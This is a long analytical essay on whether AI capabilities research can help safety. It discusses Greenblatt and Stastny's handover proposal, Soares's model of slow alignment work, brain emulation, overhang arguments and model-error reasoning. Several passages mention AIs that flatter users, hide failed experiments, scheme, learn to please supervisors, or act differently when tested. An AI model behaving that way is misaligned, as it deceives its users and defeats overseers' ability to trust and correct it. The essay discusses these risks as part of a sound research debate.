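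Targeting a narrower skill may not help, because training on one skill can improve others. Developers have found that training models on logic puzzles improves their results on unrelated mathematics. The seemingly harmless prompt "let's think step by step", a simple form of chain-of-thought prompting, worked on many kinds of problems. It also helped inspire the methods behind reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A prompt that made AI much better at moral philosophy might also make it better at planning experiments. Even if the prompt worked only for philosophy, someone could adapt the idea to other skills.

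The critic doubts that secrecy would solve this, since others may be able to reproduce a technique from even a vague description. Some of Demski's readers were more hopeful, and one suggested sharing such work only with a few trusted people, then taking it to the leading laboratories when they were making a serious effort at alignment and had only months to spare. He expected it to stay secret there for perhaps a year at most.

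Greenblatt and Stastny's plan also depends on some skills carrying over from one task to another. They hope that practice at forecasting or difficult games will improve an AI's judgement about safety strategy, and they expect a lot of carry-over in any AI capable enough for a handover. But judgement that carries over from games to safety strategy could surely carry over to AI research as well. Their proposal can still work if the training speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, but they would need to show that it does. For instance, it might halve the time a safety problem takes but save only a tenth of the time on a capabilities problem, because most of that time is spent running experiments.

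Some ways of reducing risk also need time more than they need clever AI. The critic's examples include campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new line of research and developing technology to verify how people are using computing power. If twenty such projects each lose six months, they lose ten years of work in total. AI might help some of them, but the critic doubts it would help campaigners for a pause more than their opponents, because AI companies would have the best models and the most computing power and would probably be lobbying for something else.

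The critic also thinks that AI may lack trustworthiness more than skill. An AI could be excellent at alignment research and still tell its users what they want to hear, hide a failed experiment or pursue its own aims. Current models already flatter people and are sometimes dishonest. More capable models may become good at conceptual research without special help, but nobody knows how to make them reliably trustworthy. If so, people who want a safe handover would do at least as well to work on alignment directly, for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they realise they are being tested. This work also seems less likely to make AI more powerful.

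Greenblatt and Stastny would agree with much of this. They mostly assume that other work will deal with scheming, and devote more of their essay to alignment than to improving skills. For a careful developer with months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk would come from scheming. But on the path they expect by default, they think somewhat more of it comes from AIs that lack alignment, wisdom or competence in other ways. On this view, an AI must be both trustworthy and skilled, since an honest AI with poor judgement could still recommend something disastrous.

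Greenblatt and Stastny also expect companies to neglect the skill. A company soon notices if its AI cannot write working code, but it has little commercial reason to find out whether the AI would spot a flaw in a ten-year plan for managing superintelligence. They disagree with the critic about what will happen by default. Showing that models are improving at everything would not settle this, because Greenblatt and Stastny care about which skills improve first.

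### Easy to improve, too small to matter?

Some defenders of this work say that outsiders are very unlikely to speed up the leading laboratories, because companies are spending billions on capabilities research and have presumably found all the easy improvements already. The critic finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that conceptual reasoning is neglected and that a small team could improve it a lot. If conceptual reasoning matters to AI research, a big improvement in it should matter to AI companies.

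The two claims can both be true. Companies may have left easy improvements in AI's philosophical ability unmade because few customers pay for philosophy, while thousands of people have already searched for easy improvements in coding. A team of ten could then make AI much better at philosophy without bringing powerful AI forward by more than a day or two. But this defence works only if better philosophy adds little to AI research, and the size of the company's budget doesn't establish that.

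A small team can also have a large effect. Users could prompt a model to think step by step without training a new one, and companies with enormous budgets then developed the idea further. An outsider who finds the next such idea may do very little of the total work and still make it available to everyone sooner, unless the companies were about to find it anyway.

The research could also be harmless because it fails. The critic accepts this but notes that the money and time could have gone elsewhere. A funder who assumes the research will succeed when estimating its benefit must assume the same when estimating its risk.

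### What automated research shows so far

By one company's measure, AI has already taken over a lot of research work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

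The rise makes Greenblatt and Stastny's question more urgent, since companies may hand over important work sooner than they once expected. It also strengthens the objection to their answer, because if AI leads a quarter of the work, better judgement in the AI directly helps build the next one, rather than just improving the advice it gives human researchers. The figure covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show whether safety work is falling behind, which is the most important question here.

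In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave a set of research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not just recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected the results in both of the study's cases. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

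Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sees much the same division in alignment research. He argues that AI is quickly automating the technical execution, but that people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter. For example, an AI can suggest ten mathematical definitions of deception but cannot yet be trusted to tell which of them captures what people were worried about. In March 2026, he thought this was unlikely to change within eighteen months, and he expected experienced researchers with good judgement to become more valuable as execution became easier.

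If Africa is right, the proposals address a real gap. But the two failures that Kirgis and colleagues report were in ordinary machine-learning research, where the agents could also do the engineering but still fell short. That would fit with both fields being held back by a lack of similar kinds of judgement. Two cases are too few to establish this, and authors may reject a result for many reasons, but the cases make it hard to assume that alignment research has a special need for judgement.

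Anthropic's figure suggests that capabilities research can also advance far without solving this problem, because so much of it is work that AI already does well. That fits Demski's point about feedback. Poor judgement could be holding back alignment research a great deal and capabilities research somewhat less.

### A test that could separate the skills

The critic said they would change their mind if shown an example of someone improving a narrow skill in a language model by a method that others could not use for anything more general. Greenblatt and Stastny do not give such an example, and a higher score on a philosophy test would not be enough to count as one.

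An easy first step would be to check how closely existing models' conceptual scores follow their general ability, as *Safetywashing* recommends for safety tests. It would be encouraging to find models of similar general ability with very different conceptual scores, because that would show that conceptual skill doesn't depend only on general ability. It would not show that anyone knew how to produce the difference deliberately.

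Researchers would then need an experiment, which could compare two copies of one model, one given special training in conceptual reasoning and the other given the same amount of ordinary training. Both would attempt alignment problems and capabilities problems, and judges would assess the work without knowing which copy had done it. The capabilities problems should include choosing which experiments to run as well as programming, because leaving out that kind of judgement would almost certainly make the training look safe.

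For the alignment problems, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest using unpublished research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. An AI could try to reproduce or improve on findings it had never read. Judges might still reward the AI for repeating the judges' own mistakes, so Greenblatt and Stastny propose training models with deliberately limited supervision and then checking the results with better supervision. If the models do much worse under the better check, they have probably learned to please their supervisors.

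Suppose the special training raised success on alignment problems from 30 to 50 per cent, but on capabilities problems only from 30 to 32 per cent. That would be evidence for the proposal. If success on capabilities problems also rose to 45 per cent, the training would have made the model a better researcher in general. And if the company's next ordinary model reached 48 per cent on the alignment problems three months later, most of the benefit would have been getting that ability three months earlier.

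The researchers should also give the method to a team that tries to misuse it, to test whether the team could turn a technique for better philosophy into one for better AI research with a few months and a reasonable budget. This matters more than the spillover in the first model, because publishing the technique lets everyone else try. The team would have to work under close security, and the researchers should decide beforehand what they will do with the method if the team succeeds. A method that fails this check might still be useful for safety inside a single laboratory, but only while the laboratory restricts its use and keeps it secret.

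## What can a toy model show about the net effect?

Even if an experiment showed that a method speeds up safety research a lot and capabilities research only a little, somebody would still have to decide whether the method makes the world better off. People usually do this with a toy model, the simplest of which is a ratio. For example, a researcher says that a project brings two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress, and concludes that it is good on balance.

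### Work that nobody can hurry

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on alignment theory, answered that argument with a small model in his 2022 note, *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding more people wouldn't get them done in less than 25 years, because each step in a piece builds on the one before.

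If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if the research also completes all 900 person-years of the shareable work.

You can miss this if you only compare the share of the work a project does with the share of the time it uses up. Suppose dangerous AI is 30 years away, and a project would save 300 of the 1,000 person-years but bring dangerous AI forward by six years. The project would do 30 per cent of the work and use up only 20 per cent of the time, but the long pieces, which had five years to spare, would now finish a year too late.

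Small changes to the numbers remove the harm. If researchers lost five years to the project instead of six, they would finish the long pieces just in time. If dangerous AI had been only 24 years away, the project would do no harm, because the researchers would have run out of time anyway. With plenty of staff, losing six years matters only if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 31 years from now.

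With few staff, the same project can turn failure into success. Twenty people with 40 years would complete 800 of the 900 shareable person-years and fail. The project cuts the job to 600 person-years and leaves them 34 years, which is enough. The table shows the project under four sets of assumptions. In all four, it saves 300 person-years of work and shortens the time available by six years.

| People on the shareable work | Years until dangerous AI, without the project | Years with the project | Result without the project | Result with the project |
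|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 30 | 24 | Success | Failure |
| 180 | 31 | 25 | Success | Success |
| 180 | 24 | 18 | Failure | Failure |
| 20 | 40 | 34 | Failure | Success |

Nobody knows the real date. If every date between 10 and 50 years from now were equally likely and 180 people were doing the shareable work, the project would lower the chance of success from about 63 to 48 per cent. With 20 people, it would raise the chance from about 13 to 35 per cent.

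Soares thinks alignment research is limited more by time than by a shortage of people. He imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to stop just short of AGI, and who expects the best minds in the world to join alignment research once they have a misaligned AI to study. Soares replies that they would add many researcher-years but hardly any calendar years. He thinks some problems require a person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity, and that sometimes a new generation has to learn a subject through flawed concepts before one of its members finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however large the field becomes.

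He has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time. Talented newcomers tend to start their own research direction instead of joining someone else's. One reader replied that more independent attempts make it more likely that one will work, but agreed that each may still need a minimum number of years.

The 25 years is the least certain part of the model. One commenter on the post thought that people might not need a complete theory, and that a "craft" of alignment, good enough for the next generation of systems, might be enough. Researchers could then use each aligned generation to help align the next, if they stayed ahead and AI didn't improve too suddenly. If AI can do some of the slow conceptual work, what would take people 25 years may take much less time. Another commenter pointed out that all of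 Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can divide up work very well, as they do in wartime. A defender of the model replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it.

The toy model also treats every advance in capabilities as a loss of time. But capabilities research may have long pieces of its own, and if so, helping only with work that can be split among researchers wouldn't bring AGI much closer. The commenter who raised this suspected that Soares thinks few such pieces remain. Another commenter said that capable models can help with the slow work. Their example was that the parts of a small network that reads handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those of a much larger image classifier mostly make sense. If they are right, a more capable model might shorten one of the 25-year pieces,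 a possibility Soares's toy model leaves out.

A commenter asked Soares for numbers, because the effect on timelines might be small compared with other effects, such as changing the attitudes of the people who build AI. The commenter cared more about the interval between people understanding roughly what AGI will look like and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of this interval might be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. Keeping real systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen the interval, which is a version of the overhang argument. Solving alignment also doesn't ensure that everyone uses the solution, so even finishing all 1,000 person-years of work may not make AI safe.

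Soares said his real view is more complicated than the model. He does not reject all research with side effects on capabilities, and he is much more positive about theoretical work on how agents reason, partly because it makes progress on the slow pieces. His model is therefore good evidence against relying on a ratio, but weaker evidence against any particular project, because a project's net effect depends on whether it helps with the slow pieces.

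### Worse than nothing until it is finished

Soares's model has a deadline, but in another kind of model the danger comes from partial progress. *Whole brain emulation* means running a computer program that behaves just as a human would, even over long periods. Some people who worry about AI like the idea because such a mind would start out with human values. It could think quickly, improve itself and perhaps protect everyone from AI that lacks those values. In September 2026 an opponent of this research agreed that a finished emulation would probably be worth its risks, but argued that research towards one is harmful by default.

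The opponent's argument can be drawn as a curve plotting value to the world against the share of the problem that researchers have solved. The curve is below zero from roughly 5 to 95 per cent and rises steeply only near the end. Researchers would learn how parts of the brain produce intelligence long before they could assemble a whole person, and AI developers could use that knowledge. Some features of the brain are also much harder to record than others, so a project is likely to stall in the middle of the curve.

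Machine learning could fill some of the gaps, but the opponent thinks this would make matters worse, because it is easier to train a system that works than one that works the way a human brain does. The result might behave like a particular person for 30 seconds and then drift away from that person's behavior because it learns in an inhuman way.

Even if the curve has this shape, the research could be worthwhile. Suppose a complete emulation does 10 units of good and getting stuck does 1 unit of harm. The research then does more good than harm on average if the chance of completing it is more than one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If AI developers could use the results of a stalled project only one time in five, a chance of about 2 per cent would be enough. The opponent's argument therefore holds only if success is very unlikely or partial results are very useful to AI developers.

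One commenter doubted that they would be so useful, arguing that AI companies are already improving their models without help from brains, and that researchers can see every number inside a language model yet still don't understand how it thinks. The opponent answered that the plan makes sense only if the human brain can do something that AI can't. A project close to success would have put at least part of that ability on a computer, where a company could copy it, enlarge it and train it further without understanding it.

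That answer depends on brains having a large advantage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues instead that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. It roughly estimates that a $100 million investment would bring a benefit of 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. Most of that comes from a narrow scenario in which emulations greatly reduce existential risk and a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. If emulations are uncompetitive, AI companies would also have little reason to copy a half-finished one, and the middle of the opponent's curve would be close to zero.

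Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI and its safety, mostly agreed with the opponent. If someone proposed brain emulation research without details, he would guess it was harmful, but he would want to ask what they planned to do. He favours *connectomics*, the mapping of connections between neurons. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this is the part that could help people build powerful AI. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he hoped people would work out this algorithm later rather than sooner. But scientists have already written tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he thinks a wiring map would add little to what AI developers could learn about it.

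The wiring map could add much more to the study of innate drives, including whatever makes people care about each other. Byrnes says these drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, and that specialists carefully describe about ten groups a year. At that rate a full survey would take centuries. Specialists could use the map to choose which groups to study first, and what they learned might help people design an AI's motives.

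The opponent's curve can't represent this difference, because it puts every kind of progress on one scale. A wiring map and a working copy of the cortex's learning algorithm might each count as a tenth of the way to a full emulation, even though the map could be mainly useful for alignment and the algorithm for building AGI. Byrnes also argues that a basic human wiring map might not exist until 2040 or 2050, so anyone who will need one by then has to start now. Soares might appreciate this argument.

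The opponent replied that the original argument was aimed at projects that try to produce a full emulation, not at mapping alone, but remained wary of judging projects one by one, because many people have said they were accepting a little acceleration in return for a lot of alignment progress, and the results have been bad. Byrnes agreed about the results but thought it an overreaction to dismiss every such claim. He asks whether anyone could build AGI without the discovery. If not, somebody will make the discovery before AGI arrives, so publishing it early gains little for safety. But people can build AGI without knowing how to give it good motives, so they may never learn how unless someone works on it deliberately.

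This test seems more useful than the curve, because researchers can apply it to a single result without guessing what share of the whole problem they have solved. They still have to judge what AGI requires, and they may be wrong. The opponent also thinks work that avoids the core of intelligence is probably too limited to solve alignment.

### Chalk for a climber who will fall

Safety measures may also be most dangerous when half-finished. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk she will climb higher, and the fall may kill her, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

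They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

1. A serious AI safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion counterintuitive and present the argument as a puzzle in which readers have to decide which premise to give up.

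Whether a safety measure that delays failure does more good than harm depends on how likely failure remains. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the harm AI could do doubles every year. Without the measure, AI fails in year three and does 8 units of harm. With it, AI fails in year six and does 64 units, eight times as much. But if the measure also gives people a chance to avoid failure altogether, it reduces expected harm as long as the remaining chance of failure is below one in eight. If the measure delayed failure until year nine, that chance would have to be below one in 64.

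Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become reliable enough to keep up, because the measures depend on people who make mistakes. Near-perfect safety also requires ever greater precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. And even if AI's power to protect and its power to harm were evenly matched on average, a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

People might still reject the second premise, for instance by finding the equivalent of a safety net. They might also object that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but people should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI disasters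 don't come in a fixed series, and that preventing a small one may bring the final one closer. Like Nielsen, they worry that AI that seems safe will attract more money and so develop faster.

A reader on LessWrong, in *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, objected that the main safety measure many people want is to stop AI development. In the invented example, if everyone halted AI at its year-two level, a failure would do only 4 units of harm whenever it came. The third premise is therefore false for a pause that lasts. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of taking their argument seriously, so the argument counts against measures that let people keep building more powerful systems without making them safe enough, rather than against pausing.

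Taken literally, Cappelen and colleagues' argument suggests that weak AI should be allowed to fail early, which might be convenient for a company that wanted to release a badly tested product. Soares's model implies that people should protect the available time and use it for slow safety research, though it can even support capabilities research when there are few researchers and the deadline is distant. The conclusions differ because Soares assumes that researchers can finish alignment, while Cappelen and colleagues assume that AI will fail whatever researchers do, and better logic won't settle which assumption is right.

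### Multiplying the premises

The five claims behind capabilities research for safety also form a toy model. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, as before, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. Suppose a project does 1 unit of good if they are all true, and half a unit of harm otherwise. Its expected value is 0.33 × 1 − 0.67 × 0.5, or about zero.

With these stakes, the project needs a better than one in three chance that all the claims hold. That threshold would fall to one in eleven if failure did only a tenth of a unit of harm, and rise to one in two if failure did as much harm as success did good.

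The claims are not really independent, which can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the world has an even chance of being cooperative or competitive, and each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true in a cooperative world and a 65 per cent chance in a competitive one. Each claim still has an 80 per cent chance of being true overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to about 44 per cent and the expected value to about +0.17. If the claims were always either all true or all false, the chance would be 80 per cent and the expected value +0.7.

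One claim being true can also make another less likely. The more a capability helps with research, the more an employer may want to sell it, so strong evidence that it helps safety work could be a reason to doubt that people will keep its conditions. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five claims is false each time, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is still true 80 per cent of the time, but the project never succeeds and its expected value is −0.5.

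In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a common mistake in such calculations, which is to estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that all the earlier stages have happened. One of his examples is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, without imagining how that view would change if Trump won the earlier ones.

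People can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten claims at 80 per cent each multiply to about 11 per cent. If someone splits one of those claims into two independent halves, each half should get about 89 per cent, so that the two still multiply to 80. A critic who gives each half 80 per cent has made the project look worse without learning anything about it. A defender can make the project look better by combining several doubtful steps into one claim that sounds reasonable.

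Agreeing on which premises to assess may not bring people's estimates closer together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into a series of premises and put the probability of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave three of the key premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. Comparing their estimates for each premise showed where they disagreed, but couldn't show whose estimates were better.

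### The chance that the model is wrong

All these calculations assume that the model is good enough for the job. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what happens when it might not be. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

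P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Such mistakes happen even when people are careful. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to release between 4 and 8 megatons, but it released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

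Ord and colleagues also looked at the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, vastly larger than the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found a gap in the argument. Their correction gave a lower risk, so a reassuring conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is flawed.

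The same problem arises in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should deal with such experiments. One physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but no court could be nearly that sure the calculation was right.

Ord and colleagues say their point matters mostly when the stakes are very high and the calculated probability is extremely low. If a report estimates a risk at 10 per cent, a small chance of error hardly changes the estimate. Arguments for capabilities research rarely involve probabilities anywhere near one in a billion, so the point has to be adapted for them.

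Suppose a model shows that a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the model is good enough to rely on. If the project would on average do nothing when the model is wrong, the expected benefit falls to 1.4 points, and the project is still worth doing. But if it would raise the risk by 5 points when the model is wrong, it raises the risk by 0.1 points in expectation. People who fear advanced AI already think ordinary capabilities research raises the risk. When they make an exception for one project, they should therefore expect it to do harm if their reason for the exception is mistaken.

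The net effect is also usually a small difference between two large and uncertain quantities. Suppose somebody estimates a project's benefit at 10 and its harm at 9, and each estimate is typically wrong by about 5 in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the project does more good than harm is only about 56 per cent. If the estimated benefit were 30, with the same estimated harm and the same uncertainty, they could be almost sure that it does more good than harm.

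Separate arguments for the same conclusion can make it more reliable. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider first gave reasons why any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If that were wrong, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and we would already have seen signs of charged ones in nature. If that were wrong too, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before anyone was in danger. Arguments for a capability project are seldom this independent. One might be about better auditing and another about a safer kind of AI, but both may assume that the developer will control how people use the method.

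Toy models are still useful because people have to state assumptions that they can leave unstated when they call a project "good on balance". Two researchers who disagree about whether a project helps might find that they agree about its ratio of alignment to capabilities progress and disagree only about whether any part of alignment takes 25 years. They could then look at how long comparable advances have taken, and whether more people or better tools sped them up.

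One way to find the assumption that matters most is to change one at a time, within limits a fair-minded opponent would accept, and see whether the answer changes from help to harm. In Soares's model, changing the number of researchers can reverse the answer. The date of dangerous AI determines whether the project makes any difference, but changing it alone can't turn help into harm. If no reasonable change reverses the answer, the conclusion is more convincing, but only for the factors somebody thought to include. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, left lithium-7 out of their model, and adjusting the numbers already in it would not have revealed the omission.

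## Does faster progress now prevent a sharper jump later?

Soares's model counts every year that capabilities research uses up as a loss. In another toy model, the world can get some of that time back later, when it is worth more. An *overhang* is unused potential that somebody could exploit all at once, such as idle computing power or known methods that nobody has applied. If developers ignore easy improvements for ten years, a rich company might make them all in a single year, and AI could go from harmless to dangerous before anyone had worked out what to do. Some people therefore argue for making the improvements now, while AI is still weak.

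In *What just happened?*, Ngo traces the idea at least to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Overhangs were then only a consideration in thinking about strategy, but they later became a reason to hurry.

### Time close to the danger

Everyone in this dispute agrees that faster work makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. The best version of the argument is that faster work now also gives the world more months with AI that is nearly dangerous. During those months, researchers can study systems much like the ones they fear, and governments can see what they are supposed to regulate.

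Christiano made the argument twice in 2023. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he called neglected agents "dry tinder" and defended publishing what language-model agents can and can't do, even though this might attract investment. Companies were already spending billions on making language models bigger, and he worried that they might be spending only millions on agents.

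His other statement, which Ngo quotes, comes from a retrospective on RLHF. Christiano thought that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt afterwards. He said much the same about larger models, adding that he would rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, presumably because a company already spending $10 billion can't easily multiply its budget by ten.

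Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also used the argument. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo says Altman also made this case in the blog post *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023).

Christiano guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day, the world would get about half a day back later, because somebody would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that for technical safety work, a day with very powerful AI is worth about two days in 2023, and often much more. If it is worth two, the half day gained later just makes up for the day lost now, so he was undecided on these numbers. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value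 of a day to double several more times.

Christiano tentatively guessed that improving agents does more good than harm, partly because he considers them a safer kind of AI. But he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for the sake of safety, since capabilities researchers would do it anyway. He also thought that by 2023, speeding up AI in general was probably harmful.

He is most confident about a hypothetical case in which humanity trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger number of worse computers. He thinks the world would now be safer, because developers would have found it very hard to increase their spending further, and any AI systems they built to do research would have had fewer computers to run on.

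### Three years lost, one year gained

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI becomes dangerous gradually over a range in which its abilities double four times. If developers spend heavily now, they reach this range in 2030 and cross it at two doublings a year, leaving it in 2032. If they spend later, they don't reach it until 2033, but cheaper chips and a backlog of easy improvements then let them cross it at four doublings a year, leaving it in 2034.

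Early spending gives the world two years inside the range instead of one, but takes away three years before it. This helps only if a year inside the range is worth more than three earlier years. Christiano guesses that it is worth about two, in which case early spending does harm. If the value doubled three times, as he might expect for policy, a year inside the range would be worth eight earlier years, and the benefit of early spending would far outweigh the harm.

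The value also depends on who is using the time. Someone working on one of Soares's 25-year problems may get little help from a nearly dangerous AI, and has two fewer years to finish. A team that wants to catch AIs scheming might learn more from one year with such a system than from ten years without it.

One commenter defending the argument thought the earlier years were worth little anyway, because hardly anyone outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have spent them on alignment. Christiano considered the objection that the most useful policy research might come from altruists who would do just as much of it no matter how weak AI was. He didn't find this very plausible, because the amount and quality of research had both increased as AI became more capable.

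### Were chips a fixed limit?

Early spending slows later progress only if developers run short of something. Otherwise they can use up the easy improvements and keep accelerating. Chips were the most plausible candidate. Christiano explained that if companies bought all available GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, they would get a quick boost by training bigger models the next year. A second boost would have to wait for the chipmaker TSMC to produce more, and a third for new factories.

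Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes a similar case. AI developers once needed to rent only a small amount of computing power. By the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands of GPUs, which required long negotiations and delivery times. To grow further, they need new data centres and chip factories, which take years to build.

Spending has not slowed yet. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026), and Alphabet, which owns Google, has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks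 after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026).

Not all of this money buys AI chips, and some of it pays for buildings that won't open for years. But if spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would double about every 15 months. This makes it hard to believe that early investment would soon hit a fixed limit.

The figures don't rule out a weaker claim, made by a commenter on *What just happened?*, that the supply of chips would have grown quickly whenever the race began, and faster the later it began. Another commenter thought that chip factories were already working at capacity, so more money wouldn't produce many more chips soon.

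However, if long building times would slow an early boom, they should slow a late one too. A company that suddenly wanted ten times as many chips in 2033 could outbid other customers for existing chips, but it would then have to wait for new factories and data centres to be built.

Computing would still have become cheaper during the delay. One commenter, who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing, now thinks recent events are reasonable evidence against it. They doubt that progress would have been much faster if the excitement about language models and then agents had come four years later, after another four years of Moore's law. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip tends to double about every two years, so four years would bring roughly a fourfold improvement. Spending growth of 77 per cent a year would bring almost ten times as much money over the same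 period. That growth comes largely from the excitement, so the data centres it pays for would not have been built during four quiet years.

Altman's later plans are also hard to reconcile with the argument he had given. He wanted to raise enormous amounts of money to build new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power that was supposed to limit progress. Christiano thought that faster progress in software tends to be partly offset by slower progress later, but that more or better computing power makes later progress faster still. Using his numbers, suppose that new factories bring AI forward by one day and lose us another half a day later, when each day is worth two. The total loss is then two ordinary days.

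Ngo took the plans as proof that Altman had not been honest about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, perhaps when he saw the demand for AI. Either way, people who had accepted faster progress on algorithms because chips were scarce could no longer count on chips staying scarce. A researcher who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers opposing the argument and saying "I told you so" when the company's investment in chips came to light.

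### Self-improvement without new chips

AI might also speed up its own development without more hardware. In a *software-only singularity*, AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates dramatically on existing chips. Ngo notes that many people who worry about AI, including Christiano and Greenblatt, now take this possibility seriously. Ngo doesn't expect it himself, but he thinks that anyone who does can no longer defend earlier capabilities work by arguing that a shortage of chips would slow progress later.

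Marks found this convincing, although he still accepts most of Christiano's other reasons for working on RLHF. He said the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect". This concession carries some weight because he was otherwise defending the research that Ngo criticised.

In the invented example, suppose AI-driven research raises the early developers' speed from two doublings a year to four. They then cross the dangerous range in one year, just as the late developers would. This removes the extra year, but the world still loses the three years before it.

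A defender of the argument replied that Ngo was attacking a different version from the one the defender knew. Ngo had said that if people do things earlier, they can usually do more later. The defender agreed that this is true on any given date, but said it doesn't show how fast AI will be improving when it reaches a given level of capability. If AI reaches that level sooner, the defender argued, there will be fewer chips, and even a software-only singularity would be slower because AIs doing research need chips to think and to run experiments. The defender mentioned someone who expects such a singularity and has suggested, not entirely seriously, that people "cull the GPUs" to slow it down.

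If the defender is right, AI-driven research would speed up the late developers too. If it doubles both speeds, the early developers cross the range in one year and the late ones in six months. Early spending then gains six months inside the range, half as much as before, for the same loss of earlier time. For the trade to be worthwhile, a year inside the range now has to be worth more than six earlier years.

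The defender admitted that the argument has one weakness, because impressive AI can attract more investment in hardware. For example, the early developers might make the first two doublings in a year, then attract so much money that they make the other two in six months. In all the cases compared in the table, early spending brings AI to the dangerous range three years sooner.

| What happens | Time in the range after an early start | Time in the range after a late start | Time gained | What a year in the range must be worth |
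|---|---|---|---|---|
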